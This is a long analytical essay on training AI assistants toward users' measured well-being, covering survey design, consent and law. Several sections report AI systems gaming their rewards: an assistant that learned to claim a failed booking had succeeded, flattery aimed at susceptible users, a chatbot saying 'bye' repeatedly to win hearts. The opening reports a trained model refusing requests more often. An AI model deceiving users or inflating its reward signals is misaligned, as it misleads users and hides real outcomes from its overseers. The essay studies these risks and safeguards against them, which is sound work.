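After training, the model refused at least part of the request in 40% of conversations on a test of unhealthy emotional reliance on AI, up from 7%. Its score on the test rose from 0.825 to a perfect 1.000. Refusals don't explain all of this improvement, because the trained model also scored higher on conversations where neither version refused. But the test doesn't measure how a refusal affects the user, who might phone a friend or spend the evening alone feeling rejected. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, which is still rare but would affect many people in a widely used product.

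### What companies say and what they disclose

AI companies increasingly say that users' long-term good is one of their aims. Jagadeesh and colleagues write that AI systems should promote "long-term well-being", and that aligned behaviour means more than short-term satisfaction. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction, but the training signals it listed soon afterwards included no survey of how users were doing later.

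In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants its models to have, Anthropic asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. In a method like Constitutional AI, which Anthropic also developed, the training signal for flourishing is a grader's opinion of what would be good for the user, not evidence of how users are doing.

Google's and Meta's clearest disclosures are about their recommender systems. YouTube, which Google owns, has described how it predicts satisfaction with videos, and Meta has described how it predicts whether posts are worth people's time. Both train on survey answers, which the published methods for assistants don't do, but the survey questions are about the content rather than the user's well-being. Meta trained one of its chatbots on heart reactions to individual messages.

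A developer could already be comparing its models by their users' well-being, or even training on it, without having disclosed this. For years, outsiders didn't know about the 2018 survey of 100,000 Facebook users, and companies have little reason to publish null results.

| System | What the system was trained or set to favour | Did anyone measure users' well-being afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps | Steps in the 30 minutes after each decision | The target was activity, not general well-being |
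| YouTube | Predicted answers about videos, along with engagement | Cunningham and colleagues report no result |
| Facebook, 2018 | Interactions between people | Yes, with no difference after six months |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge | Posts that met criteria set by researchers | Yes, with an effect of −0.003 SD |
| RLHS | Ratings given after simulated consequences | No |
| RLVER | The emotion score of a simulated user | No |
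| OpenAI's beneficial traits | Replies that met criteria for 15 traits | No |

### The comparison nobody has run

Some advocates of well-being research claimed in 2026 that nobody had tested whether a model trained to support flourishing improves its users' measured flourishing. This appears to be true of general-purpose assistants. In its experiment, OpenAI trained a model for traits that should benefit people but didn't follow any users. Kirk and colleagues did follow users, but they varied only how warm the chatbot was.

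Therabot is a partial exception, since its developers trained it to treat mental health problems and its users' symptoms improved. But symptoms are only part of well-being, and the trial compared Therabot's users with people on a waiting list, so it can't show what the special training added. Measuring that would require giving some people the specially trained model and others the same model without the training.

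OpenAI already has such a pair in its trait-trained model and the baseline. It could randomly assign users to one or the other and survey them at the start and after three months. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD would take about 865 people per group, as in the earlier calculation, and detecting 0.03 SD would take about 9,600. Both numbers are small for a company with OpenAI's reach, although it would need to invite many more people to get that many complete answers. OpenAI could also use the trial to test whether users who had shown signs of emotional reliance before it began were better off with the model that refused more often.

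## Would systems learn to raise the reports instead of improving lives?

If users of a model trained on well-being surveys reported better lives than users of the baseline, their lives might be better, or the model might only have changed how they answer. Nobody appears to have tested such a model for report inflation, a rise in reported well-being without an equal rise in well-being itself. But models trained on simpler kinds of feedback have learned to exploit it, and small biases in survey answers could easily exceed the small benefits AI systems have had so far.

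### Ten units of effort

A survey score has three parts:

S = W + B + E

W is how well the user's life is going, E is random survey error, and B is bias from anything the AI system does that changes the user's answer without changing their life. Averaging over many users removes most of E but none of B. A system trained to raise the average score is rewarded as much for raising B as for raising W, so training favours whichever is easier to raise.

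Suppose training can change an assistant's behaviour by at most ten units of effort. A unit of real help, such as better advice about a relationship, raises both the user's actual well-being and their reported well-being by 0.02 SD. A unit of cheering the user up just before the survey raises only their reported well-being, by 0.05 SD.

| How the ten units are spent | Change in life | Change in report, known survey date | Change in report, random survey date |
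|---|---|---|---|
| All on real help | +0.20 SD | +0.20 SD | +0.20 SD |
| Five on each | +0.10 SD | +0.35 SD | +0.15 SD |
| All on cheering | 0 | +0.50 SD | +0.10 SD |

If the survey always comes at the same time, training favours cheering users up just before it. Reports rise by 0.5 SD even though nobody is better off, and a developer who looked only at the survey would think the assistant had done more good than Flourish.

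The last column assumes that, with random survey dates, the cheering falls just before a survey only one time in five, so each unit of cheering adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 SD on average. Real help now adds twice as much. The two are equal when the cheering is well timed two times in five. An assistant that could guess the date more often than that, perhaps because users mention the survey, would again do better by cheering.

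In practice, returns would probably diminish, so training would produce a mixture of cheering and real help. If the first unit of cheering adds 0.05 SD, the second 0.04 and the third 0.03, training will put three units into cheering and the rest into real help, which by then is at least as good a use of them. Reports then rise by 0.12 + 0.14 = 0.26 SD, while lives improve by 0.14 SD. This could be harder to notice than pure inflation, because the assistant has become more helpful, though the real gain is only about half the reported one.

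These figures are invented, but even a small bias can matter. An assistant could raise reported life satisfaction by 0.1 SD just by getting one user in five to answer a point higher. Training would also detect the cheering sooner, because larger effects need smaller samples. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 6,300 people per group, while detecting 0.02 SD takes about 39,000.

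### Six ways to get a better score

Cheering users up raises their scores because people's mood when they answer affects how they judge their whole lives. If users whose chats in week twelve were funny or flattering give slightly higher scores, training will make such chats more common.

An assistant could also tell users that their lives are going well. Suppose it begins every chat with the user who worries about a partner by telling them how far they have come since March. After three months, the user may rate their life 7 instead of 6, even though the partner still avoids making plans. Encouragement can be accurate, and some people underrate their lives, but the assistant earns the same reward whether or not what it says is true.

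Lowering people's standards has a similar effect. The assistant might tell the same user every week that most partners reply late and few couples plan ahead. The user comes to expect less and starts to find the relationship satisfactory. This user answers the survey honestly, so whether the score is inflated depends on what well-being is. Someone who equates it with satisfaction by a person's own standards might accept the higher score as a real improvement, while an objective list theorist would say nothing about the relationship had improved.

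An assistant can also raise the average score without changing anyone's answer if unhappy users leave or stop answering the survey, as in the earlier example of a version that annoyed struggling users. Training could therefore reward an assistant for being curt or unhelpful when users bring up distressing subjects.

In-app surveys, like the one in the Ash study, are especially vulnerable to this. Van Swearingen and colleagues write that mental health systems of this type use reinforcement learning with rewards focused on health improvement, though they don't describe training Ash on the survey answers. If such a reward came from an in-app survey, losing unhappy users would increase the reward.

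An assistant that makes people feel worse without it would distort a trial in which some users take a break. Suppose users report an average well-being of 6.5 both with the assistant and during a break, so its measured effect is zero. A new version then makes people so attached that the average during a break drops to 6.0. Every answer is accurate, and the measured effect is now +0.5, but the assistant has made nobody better off. This is a realistic concern because Kirk and colleagues found that, over a month, people grew sadder about losing their chatbot.

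Finally, a system can exploit errors in a model that predicts the survey answers. If users who write "I feel much better" usually give high scores, the model may predict a high score whenever that phrase appears. The assistant could then raise the predicted score by asking "Feeling any better?" until the user writes it, even if the user's actual survey answer stayed the same.

None of the six requires an intention to deceive. Training makes whatever behavior came before high scores more common, even if the system does not represent the survey. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, make this point with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase that competence often precedes comprehension. An assistant can even tell users that their lives are going well using only true statements, if it leaves out the bad news. A system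 that understood how its reward worked could go further and raise the scores deliberately, for example by delaying a difficult conversation until after the survey.

### What happened with simpler feedback

The available evidence is about feedback on conversations and replies, not surveys about people's lives. It shows that systems can learn to exploit what people or models reward, but not how often they would do so if the reward came from a survey sent weeks later.

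Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model from Meta on feedback from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, training made the behaviour these users approved of more likely. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users gave worse feedback when told about the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

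In another setting, users asked for support with harmful habits, and only some of them gave positive feedback when the assistant encouraged the habit. The researchers described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while responding appropriately to everyone else. The result held when the researchers stopped describing these users as gullible. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training.

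A well-being reward could encourage similar targeting. If flattery raises the reports of 2% of users by one SD, the average rises by 0.02 SD, which is the same increase as giving every user one unit of real help in the earlier example.

The experiment used simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people would respond this way. Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. But those are old models, and the main experiments used conversations of only one or two turns. With rewards covering up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. A three-month reward would be far harder to optimise, so these results are weak evidence about how quickly a system would learn to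 exploit one.

The incentive also exists outside simulations. *Who's in Charge?* found that real users tended to favour potentially disempowering conversations in their thumbs-up ratings, for every type of disempowerment it studied and across subject areas. The study did not train a model on those ratings. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update did use such ratings, but it also included other changes.

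Meta's training on "love" reactions is the clearest case with real users. Han and colleagues combined a reward for predicted "love" reactions with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared versions that gave the first reward different weights.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
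| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not tried to leave. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking and say they saw it only in that version. But the version with less weight on hearts also said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, and both versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline did.

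Before Meta trained a chatbot on the reward model, the model's average predictions correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts, across ten earlier versions that had not been optimised for hearts. A well-being predictor could perform just as well on past versions and still reward the wrong behaviour once training began. Hearts did increase in the live test, so the main weakness was in what they measured. A similar problem with well-being would appear as a real rise in survey answers without a matching improvement in users' lives.

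In other projects, models have exploited errors in the models used to judge them. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model learned to get high scores from a small AI judge by writing overlong replies, giving needless reassurance and repeating what the other speaker had said. The researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, but the model learned new ones. It is encouraging that the tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5. However, the researchers had not trained the model against Opus, so it had no chance to learn Opus's own weaknesses.

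*Echo-N1* (2025) found severe reward hacking when it trained an empathetic chatbot with a reward model that scored replies on a continuous scale. Yes-or-no rewards and comparisons with a reference answer made training more robust. *RLVER* (2025) used a simulated user's emotion score partly to avoid reward hacking. But if the simulated user cheers up too easily when praised, the chatbot can still learn to give empty praise.

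### When the system can change the judge

These results fit a broader theory about people whose judgements an AI system can influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) uses a variable θ to represent everything that affects a person's evaluations, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores actions by a fixed rule, but in this model the system's actions can change θ, and therefore the score the person would give to the same action.

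For example, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. He dislikes the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. After two recommendations the total is zero, and after three it is +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. If only his final judgement counts, converting him is the best policy even for a system that plans a single step.

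An outcome survey is similar to the final judgement, because the person taking it has already spent months with the assistant. Carroll and colleagues put ordinary RLHF in the same category, because it also asks people to judge responses they have already read. But a survey at three months gives the system more time to change the person taking it.

Their example of Alice is closer to the case of an AI assistant. She wants to eat more healthily and asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Because developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it soothes her worries about her health instead of encouraging better habits. In the end Alice is truly satisfied, and a later survey would count this as a success, although she would have been horrified at the start.

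Delaying the survey helps with only some kinds of influence. A good mood may fade within a month, and a later survey can also reveal harm that takes time to appear, but lowered standards may last for years. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases in which the system can permanently change a person. They prove that if the changed person gives higher scores on average, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change.

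They compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. One judges everything by the user's original standards, which would stop an assistant from gaining by lowering them but would also prevent welcome changes of mind. A therapy chatbot could keep supporting a user's unhealthy beliefs because the user held them at the start. A stricter objective allows only policies that every possible version of the user would consider at least as good as having no AI system, and in Bob's case the only such policy is to do nothing.

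Everitt and colleagues distinguish between changing the program that calculates the reward and corrupting the information that the program receives. In their example of corrupted information, a robot that earns reward for the diamonds its camera shows in a certain area can earn more by sticking pictures of diamonds to the lens. Report inflation resembles this, since the survey and the scoring rule stay the same but the answers no longer reflect people's lives as they usually would.

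One of their solutions is to base the reward on the whole history of what the system did and observed. A developer could, for example, give less credit for a high survey score that followed a week of unusual flattery. Another solution is to base the reward on the system's own best estimate of the situation, which should reflect its knowledge that the diamonds are only pictures. Both solutions depend on enough evidence about what happened. The robot can look at the diamonds without the pictures in the way, but nobody can observe well-being directly to check an estimate of it.

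Everitt and colleagues also doubt that isolating the reward process will work against systems of unlimited ability. A developer can put a robot's camera out of its reach, but complete isolation is impossible in principle for an assistant, because the person who answers the well-being survey is also the person the assistant is meant to help.

### What safeguards miss

An independent organisation could send the surveys and withhold the dates and individual answers from the assistant and the developer. This would stop the assistant from preparing users for a particular survey, and users might answer more frankly if the developer weren't asking. However, the assistant's earlier influence on users would still affect their answers. Someone who has learned from the assistant to expect little from a partner will give an independent surveyor the same answer they would give the developer.

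Asking for reports at random times reduces the reward an assistant can get from brief boosts in mood, as in the effort example, but it doesn't stop the assistant from cheering users up every day. If that leaves them in a better mood most of the time, a hedonist would count it as a real benefit. Even then, the assistant could get more reward from a life-satisfaction question than the improvement in mood justifies.

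Friends and clinicians can notice things that users don't report. A friend might say that the user has stopped coming to dinner, even though the user says life is going well. But friends see only part of a person's life, and they have their own interests. After a frank conversation, a partner who liked being left alone may report that the user has become difficult. Clinicians are more detached, but much of what they know comes from the patient, so the patient's false beliefs and lower standards can affect their reports too.

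Behavioural checks, such as the Ash study's question about how many days users had left home, depend less on opinion, but they can also become targets. An assistant rewarded for days out could send people on pointless errands. Van Swearingen and colleagues also asked how strongly users agreed with "I have special abilities that others do not", to check whether the chatbot was inflating their views of themselves. The average barely moved, from 2.19 to 2.18 on a four-point scale. This is mildly reassuring, but an average can hide a few users whose self-image has become badly distorted.

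Developers can also test directly for manipulation before release. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the US, the UK and India. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques, whether people's beliefs change, and whether their behaviour changes when they make decisions with real stakes. A model trained on well-being could be tested similarly. But tests that resemble ordinary use may miss behaviour aimed at a small minority of users. The public tests did so in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, who recommend also inspecting suspicious conversations from the training data.

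Fixed reference questions can reveal a change in users' standards. The survey could describe the life of an imaginary person and ask users to rate it at the start and again after three months. Suppose a user's rating of their own life rises from 5 to 6.5, while their rating of the imaginary life rises from 5 to 6. About one point of the first rise may come from using the scale more generously, which leaves half a point to explain. This method wouldn't detect an assistant that persuades users that their own lives in particular are going well. If the description covers life as a whole, the method could also miss that a user has lowered their standards for one relationship.

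The developer can keep a holdout group on an older version of the assistant and check whether gains in the training survey also appear on measures not used in training. Suppose that in past updates, each 0.10 SD gain in the survey came with a 0.06 SD reduction in loneliness. A new version raises the survey score by 0.30 SD but reduces loneliness by only 0.02 SD instead of the expected 0.18. Detecting that shortfall of 0.16 SD takes only about 610 people per group, so gross inflation of the survey scores would be fairly easy to find.

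If users lower their standards, though, their answers to both questionnaires could improve, and the check would miss this. The check also becomes less useful if the developer keeps rejecting versions until one passes, because the developer is then selecting on the loneliness scale too. To find out whether using an assistant has made it painful to be without it, the developer would need a comparison group that never used it, since former users may be suffering from losing it.

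Another safeguard is to limit how far training can change the policy. Han and colleagues found that reducing the weight on hearts effectively limited exploitation. But a limit restricts real help as well as inflated reports. If the assistant in the effort example has three units of effort instead of ten and knows the survey date, it will still use them all on cheering. Reports will rise by 0.15 SD instead of 0.50 SD without any improvement in people's lives.

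The usual penalty for drifting from the original model is also averaged across conversations, so it may stay small even if the assistant changes drastically in 2% of them and hardly at all in the rest. Developers would need to look for large changes within small groups of users. Han and colleagues suggest optimising for hearts only where a reply also scores highly for helpfulness. A well-being reward could have similar conditions for honesty and accuracy, although these would depend on the quality of the models judging the replies.

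Anderson and colleagues want explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement during training. They warn that systems can exploit substitutes for well-being, such as engagement, but do not answer the objection that systems could exploit the follow-up surveys themselves. Limiting manipulation requires detecting it, which Williams and colleagues found difficult. They used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking example, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Adding ordinary safety training made the models look safer on tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

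### Are well-being reports easier to game than ratings?

Well-being reports are probably harder than ratings to exploit within a single conversation. A joke that gets a high rating will rarely change the user's life-satisfaction score three months later. Reports are also scarce and noisy, so a system has fewer chances to learn which tricks work, though the noise also makes it harder to learn what really helps people.

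Over several months, reports may be easier to exploit, because the assistant has time to change what users believe and expect. It also has a lot of information about the person reporting. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who judge it, so it can't target their individual weaknesses. Inflated reports are also harder to detect than many inflated ratings. If a programmer approves broken code, someone can run it and find the error, but there is no equivalent test for a person's report that life is going well.

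The risk also depends on how a developer uses the reports. Comparing a few finished versions every three months gives a system little opportunity to learn to inflate the reports. Training with a model that predicts users' answers would be much faster, but it would bring back many of the weaknesses of ratings. Developers who use such a predictor should keep checking it against new surveys from randomly assigned users, and stop training when the predicted gains no longer appear in the real answers. That check would catch errors in the predictor but not inflation in the survey answers themselves.

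## What must users consent to?

Guarding against inflated reports takes extra surveys and random assignment, and both depend on what users have agreed to. A single "I agree" button could give the developer three separate permissions: to record how users are doing, to randomly assign them a version of the system, and to steer them towards a target that somebody else chose.

### Three permissions

| What the user permits | A case where only this happens | Main risk to the user |
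|---|---|---|
| Recording | A developer surveys users' well-being each quarter and changes nothing | A leak, or use of the answers for advertising |
| Random assignment | A developer tests two versions and compares only how often people return | Getting the worse version |
| Influence | Everyone receives an assistant trained on other people's survey answers | Moving towards a life the user doesn't want |

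The user who keeps asking about a partner might agree to answer a survey every three months without agreeing to let a coin toss decide whether they get comforting or frank replies during the worst weeks of the relationship. Someone who joins a trial of both versions may not realise that the developer will train the next version to raise life satisfaction. They may care more about keeping a promise or having children, even if that makes them less satisfied.

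Influence affects far more people than the other two. In the earlier example, 100,000 of a million users answered the survey, but all million would get the assistant trained on those answers. Refusing the survey protects people from recording but not from influence, so a developer who wants consent to influence has to ask the users of the finished product as well as the people in the trial.

It is also unclear what users could agree to, since nobody knows the effects beforehand. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (Puschmann and Bozdag, 2014) discusses Van de Poel's question of whether consent to unknown hazards makes sense. It describes a more modest standard, under which experimenters tell people about the experiment and its known risks, let them stop, and notify them when it ends. That would work for a three-month trial, but less well for an assistant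 that people use for years, because the assistant may have changed what they want by the time they reconsider.

### What Facebook did in 2012

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread between friends online. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published the results in PNAS. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. In one experiment, Facebook left out each positive post with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user, and in the other it did the same with negative posts. The posts stayed visible on friends' own pages. For control groups, Facebook left out a similar share of posts at random.

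People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per 1,000 words they wrote, and people who saw fewer negative posts used about 0.7 fewer negative words. Both effects were around 0.02 standard deviations. The average participant wrote a little under 200 words that week, so the first effect was roughly one fewer positive word for every five people. The researchers counted words and never asked anyone how they felt, so the study is weak evidence about mood.

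The paper's claim to informed consent rested on Facebook's Data Use Policy, which every user accepts before opening an account. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided the study fell outside its ethics programme because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. A month after publication, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, expressed concern in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. He added that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules that contain those principles.

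According to Puschmann and Bozdag, the legal scholar James Grimmelmann holds that informed consent requires at least a description of the research, its foreseeable risks, someone to contact, and a way to opt out without penalty. In his view, Facebook had not effectively provided these. Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014) mentions doubts about whether the terms allowing research were in effect at the time.

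Experts also disagreed about whether a clause on research to improve the site covered an experiment like this one. A generous reading would cover recording and perhaps random assignment. It is much harder to read the clause as permission to change how people feel, which is what angered many of the experts. The Atlantic's *The Test We Can—and Should—Run on Facebook* recalls a 1959 essay in which the sociologist Edward Shils urged leading social scientists to oppose the manipulation of other people's inner lives.

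### The reply that companies test all the time

Constant testing had already shaped Facebook's feed. It showed each user about 300 items, chosen from an average of 1,500, according to Puschmann and Bozdag. If Facebook had shown everyone fewer negative posts without measuring anything, few people would have noticed. Publishing the test let outsiders examine it, but outrage at the publication may lead companies to keep their results private.

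Michelle Meyer, who studies research ethics, gives the most careful version of this reply. In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, Meyer (2015) imagines a chief executive who suspects that employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them what their peers save. Nobody would object if she sent everyone the old letter or everyone the new one. If she sends each letter to a random half, she learns which one helps, yet people may feel that she has experimented on them. Meyer calls this reaction the A/B illusion, because sending everyone an untested letter also exposes employees to unknown effects without their consent.

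I think she is right about such cases, but her conditions exclude many tests. The test must be low-risk and aim to find out how a practice affects the people subject to it, and asking for consent must threaten the validity of the result, not merely be inconvenient. The dating site OkCupid told pairs of users that they were a 90% match when its algorithm rated them a 20% match. Nobody would defend giving false scores to every customer, so her argument can't justify giving them to some. Her conditions could allow a test of two versions of an assistant that are both honest but differ in frankness, but not a test of a version that hides bad news to raise survey scores.

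Meyer also supports review by people outside the project and telling participants afterwards. She argues that a company with conflicting evidence about whether its product harms users has a responsibility to investigate. That is a strong argument for measuring well-being. But the A/B illusion concerns random assignment, and it does not entitle a developer to store answers about depression or to train every later version towards a target.

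Researchers dispute how common it is for people to object to an experiment comparing two policies they would accept separately. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found that people often do. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that this finding depends on a statistical error, and that correcting it removes the effect in the seven scenarios they tested. On their account, people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike its worst version. If so, a developer should worry less about the word "experiment" and more about whether every version is acceptable. Straub, in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, reports that nearly 40% of users value transparency above any other feature of social media experiments, including their purpose and impact.

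### What the law requires

**Health data in the EU.** The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts information about physical or mental health in a special category that companies may not process unless an exception applies. For a chatbot developer, the obvious exception is explicit consent to a specified purpose. Answers to a depression questionnaire are clearly health data. A 0–10 life-satisfaction score is less clearly so, but a developer who uses it to identify struggling users would be wise to treat it the same way. Consent to a survey "to understand our users" would not cover training, so the request has to name training. Users can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting.

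**Manipulation in the EU.** Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

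Cheering users up before a survey would probably not meet the harm condition. Persuading someone that an abusive relationship is normal might, if it led them to stay. It is less clear whether a technique counts as "purposefully" manipulative if the system learned it in training without anyone intending it. The prohibition has applied since February 2025. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that authorities must assess each case individually. The prohibition's wording contains no exception for users who agreed to the influence.

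**Emotion recognition in the EU.** The Act's rules on emotion recognition cover systems that use biometric data, such as faces, according to Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats*. The Act bans these systems in workplaces and schools, with some medical and safety exceptions. The rules could therefore apply to a developer who estimated mood from smiles, as the Google researchers did, but would not apply to one who estimated it from typed messages. This distinction is odd, since someone's messages about a divorce can reveal far more than their smile. The GDPR still applies in both cases.

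**Human-like AI services in China.** China's interim measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, come closest to regulating well-being training itself. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the exclusions, such as work assistants and question-answering tools that don't involve such interaction. A general assistant might start outside the rules and come under them once it adds a mode that offers people emotional support over months.

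Article 16 requires separate consent before a provider trains a model on interaction data that counts as sensitive personal information, unless another law provides otherwise, according to the full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Users must also be able to copy and delete their chat history. If an assistant asks how someone is feeling and the provider trains on the reply, accepting the terms of service as a whole would probably not be enough.

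Article 10 prohibits providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Article 8 also prohibits pandering to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. A well-being reward that includes contact with friends would fit these rules better than an engagement reward, though a regulator who read "controlling users' psychology" broadly could apply it to well-being training too. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but authorities can order a provider to stop the service.

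California and New York have passed laws requiring providers of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is not human and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither law sets out rules for training on well-being surveys, so a developer would have to look to privacy and consumer law for those. According to Help Net Security, most rules in this area rely on telling users that they are dealing with a machine. That disclosure doesn't tell users what the developer trained the machine to achieve.

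None of these rules clearly requires developers to ask users whether they accept measured well-being as the training target. A company could get valid consent to record answers and train on them, then give everyone an assistant trained toward a goal the company never explained.

### Volunteers and withdrawals

Asking for consent changes who is in the data. Suppose 20% of users agree to join a trial of a franker assistant, mostly people who like candour. It raises their well-being by 0.10 SD but would lower everyone else's by 0.05 SD. The trial would correctly report a gain of 0.10 SD for volunteers. If the developer then gave the franker version to everyone, the average effect would be

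0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × (−0.05) = −0.02 SD

Random assignment within the trial doesn't prevent this mistake. Weighting the results by age or country prevents it only if those characteristics explain who likes candour.

The conflict is smaller if the franker version stays optional, because its future users will resemble the volunteers who tested it and the results will apply to them. Selection bias becomes a problem when a developer tests something on people who chose it and later makes it the default.

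When the developer asks for consent also matters. If it waits until the end of the trial to ask permission to use survey answers, users upset by the frank version may refuse more often, which would make the two groups no longer comparable. Asking everyone before assigning them to groups avoids that bias, though people can still drop out later.

Full disclosure can distort the answers too, for example if users know that they have the version "designed to make you happier". In Meyer's example, telling employees about the two letters would spoil the comparison. Grimmelmann replies that researchers can't weigh this risk against consent, because consent would then never be viable. A workable compromise, borrowed from medical trials, is for the developer to tell users about all the versions, the survey and the intended use of the answers, but to wait until the trial ends to tell them which version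 they had.

Withdrawal is harder to honour. A developer can easily delete someone's survey answer from a database, but its influence is already spread across billions of numbers in the trained model. Removing that influence exactly would require retraining the model without it. Developers could instead collect withdrawals and leave those answers out whenever they refit the model that predicts well-being, which they need to do regularly. But an assistant already trained with the old predictor would still be influenced by those answers. To be honest with users, developers should explain this in the consent form before people answer.

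Withdrawals can also hide harm. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 users lost a full SD. If they regret taking part and delete their answers, the measured gain rises from 0.045 to 0.10 SD. A developer could ask people who withdraw from training whether it may still count their answers in evaluation. It should also compare how many people withdraw from each version, since more withdrawals from one version are a warning sign.

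### People who can't agree, or whom nobody asked

Children can't give the same consent as adults, and their parents' agreement solves only part of the problem. Under China's measures, providers need a guardian's consent to offer human-like services to anyone under 14, and they may not offer virtual partners or relatives to any minor. Providers must also let parents receive safety alerts and see an overview of their child's use. That may protect a child in danger, but a teenager who talks to an assistant about conflict at home may answer a survey less frankly if a parent could learn about it. The parent and the teenager may also want the assistant to pursue different aims.

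Excluding minors from the data avoids some of these difficulties. But teenagers who use the product would then get an assistant trained on what helps adults, and the developer would have no evidence about whether it helps teenagers. Studying minors separately, with independent review and without training on their answers, seems a better compromise.

People in crisis present a similar dilemma. Someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality may be unable to weigh a request to join an experiment, so the developer shouldn't rely on consent obtained at that moment. But the experiment would lose the users for whom the assistant's replies matter most if it left these people out. A developer could ask all users in advance what may happen to their data if they later become very distressed, and give anyone in danger the best available response, whichever version of the assistant they are using.

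A developer who asks users about their mental state will also get some answers that call for intervention. China's measures require a provider to intervene when a user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, and to contact their guardian or emergency contact. This could save lives, but users who expect the provider to call someone they know may stop admitting that they feel hopeless. Their well-being scores would then rise because they no longer felt safe answering honestly. The developer should therefore tell users before the survey which answers will lead it to contact someone.

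A user's friends and partners do not consent to the training. Help Net Security points out that a sycophantic chatbot can harm people around the user, who have no way to identify its influence. Well-being training could cause the same problem, though with a better motive. Suppose an assistant advises a user to stop caring for an ill parent and leave it to a sister. The user's life-satisfaction score rises by 1 point and the sister's falls by 2. Because the developer surveys only the user, training favours the advice.

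A friend's advice can affect other people this way too, and nobody asks the sister of the person being advised for permission. An assistant differs because one training target can push millions of conversations in the same direction, which is why Anderson and colleagues want constraints on harm to others. Occasional surveys of willing partners or relatives could show whether such constraints work, though users may never invite the people with the most to complain about.

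A user's messages can include information about other people. The user can agree to training on their own account of a bad month, but can't consent for the partner whose drinking caused it. Removing names helps little if the remaining details identify the partner.

### When the assistant withholds what someone asked for

The user who worries about a partner might write, "I know what you think, just tell me it will be fine." An assistant trained on well-being might decline because reassurance is associated with lower well-being scores three months later. A critic would call this paternalism because the assistant overrides a competent adult's request for that adult's own good, based on an average that may not apply to them.

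The strength of the charge depends on what the assistant does. If it adds an unwelcome fact and then complies, the user still makes the decision. OpenAI's trained model did this when it warned about sedative withdrawal before suggesting films. An open refusal takes away one option, although the user can look elsewhere. Quietly giving a weaker version of what the user asked for is the worst of these, because the user doesn't know there is anything to object to.

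Anderson and colleagues defend some pushback by comparing a good assistant to a parent who doesn't give a child sweets on every request, and to a therapist who doesn't accept everything a client says. Only the therapist is a good model for an assistant that serves adults, because a parent's authority doesn't depend on the child's permission. A therapist's client is an adult who chose to come, knows roughly what therapy is for, and can leave.

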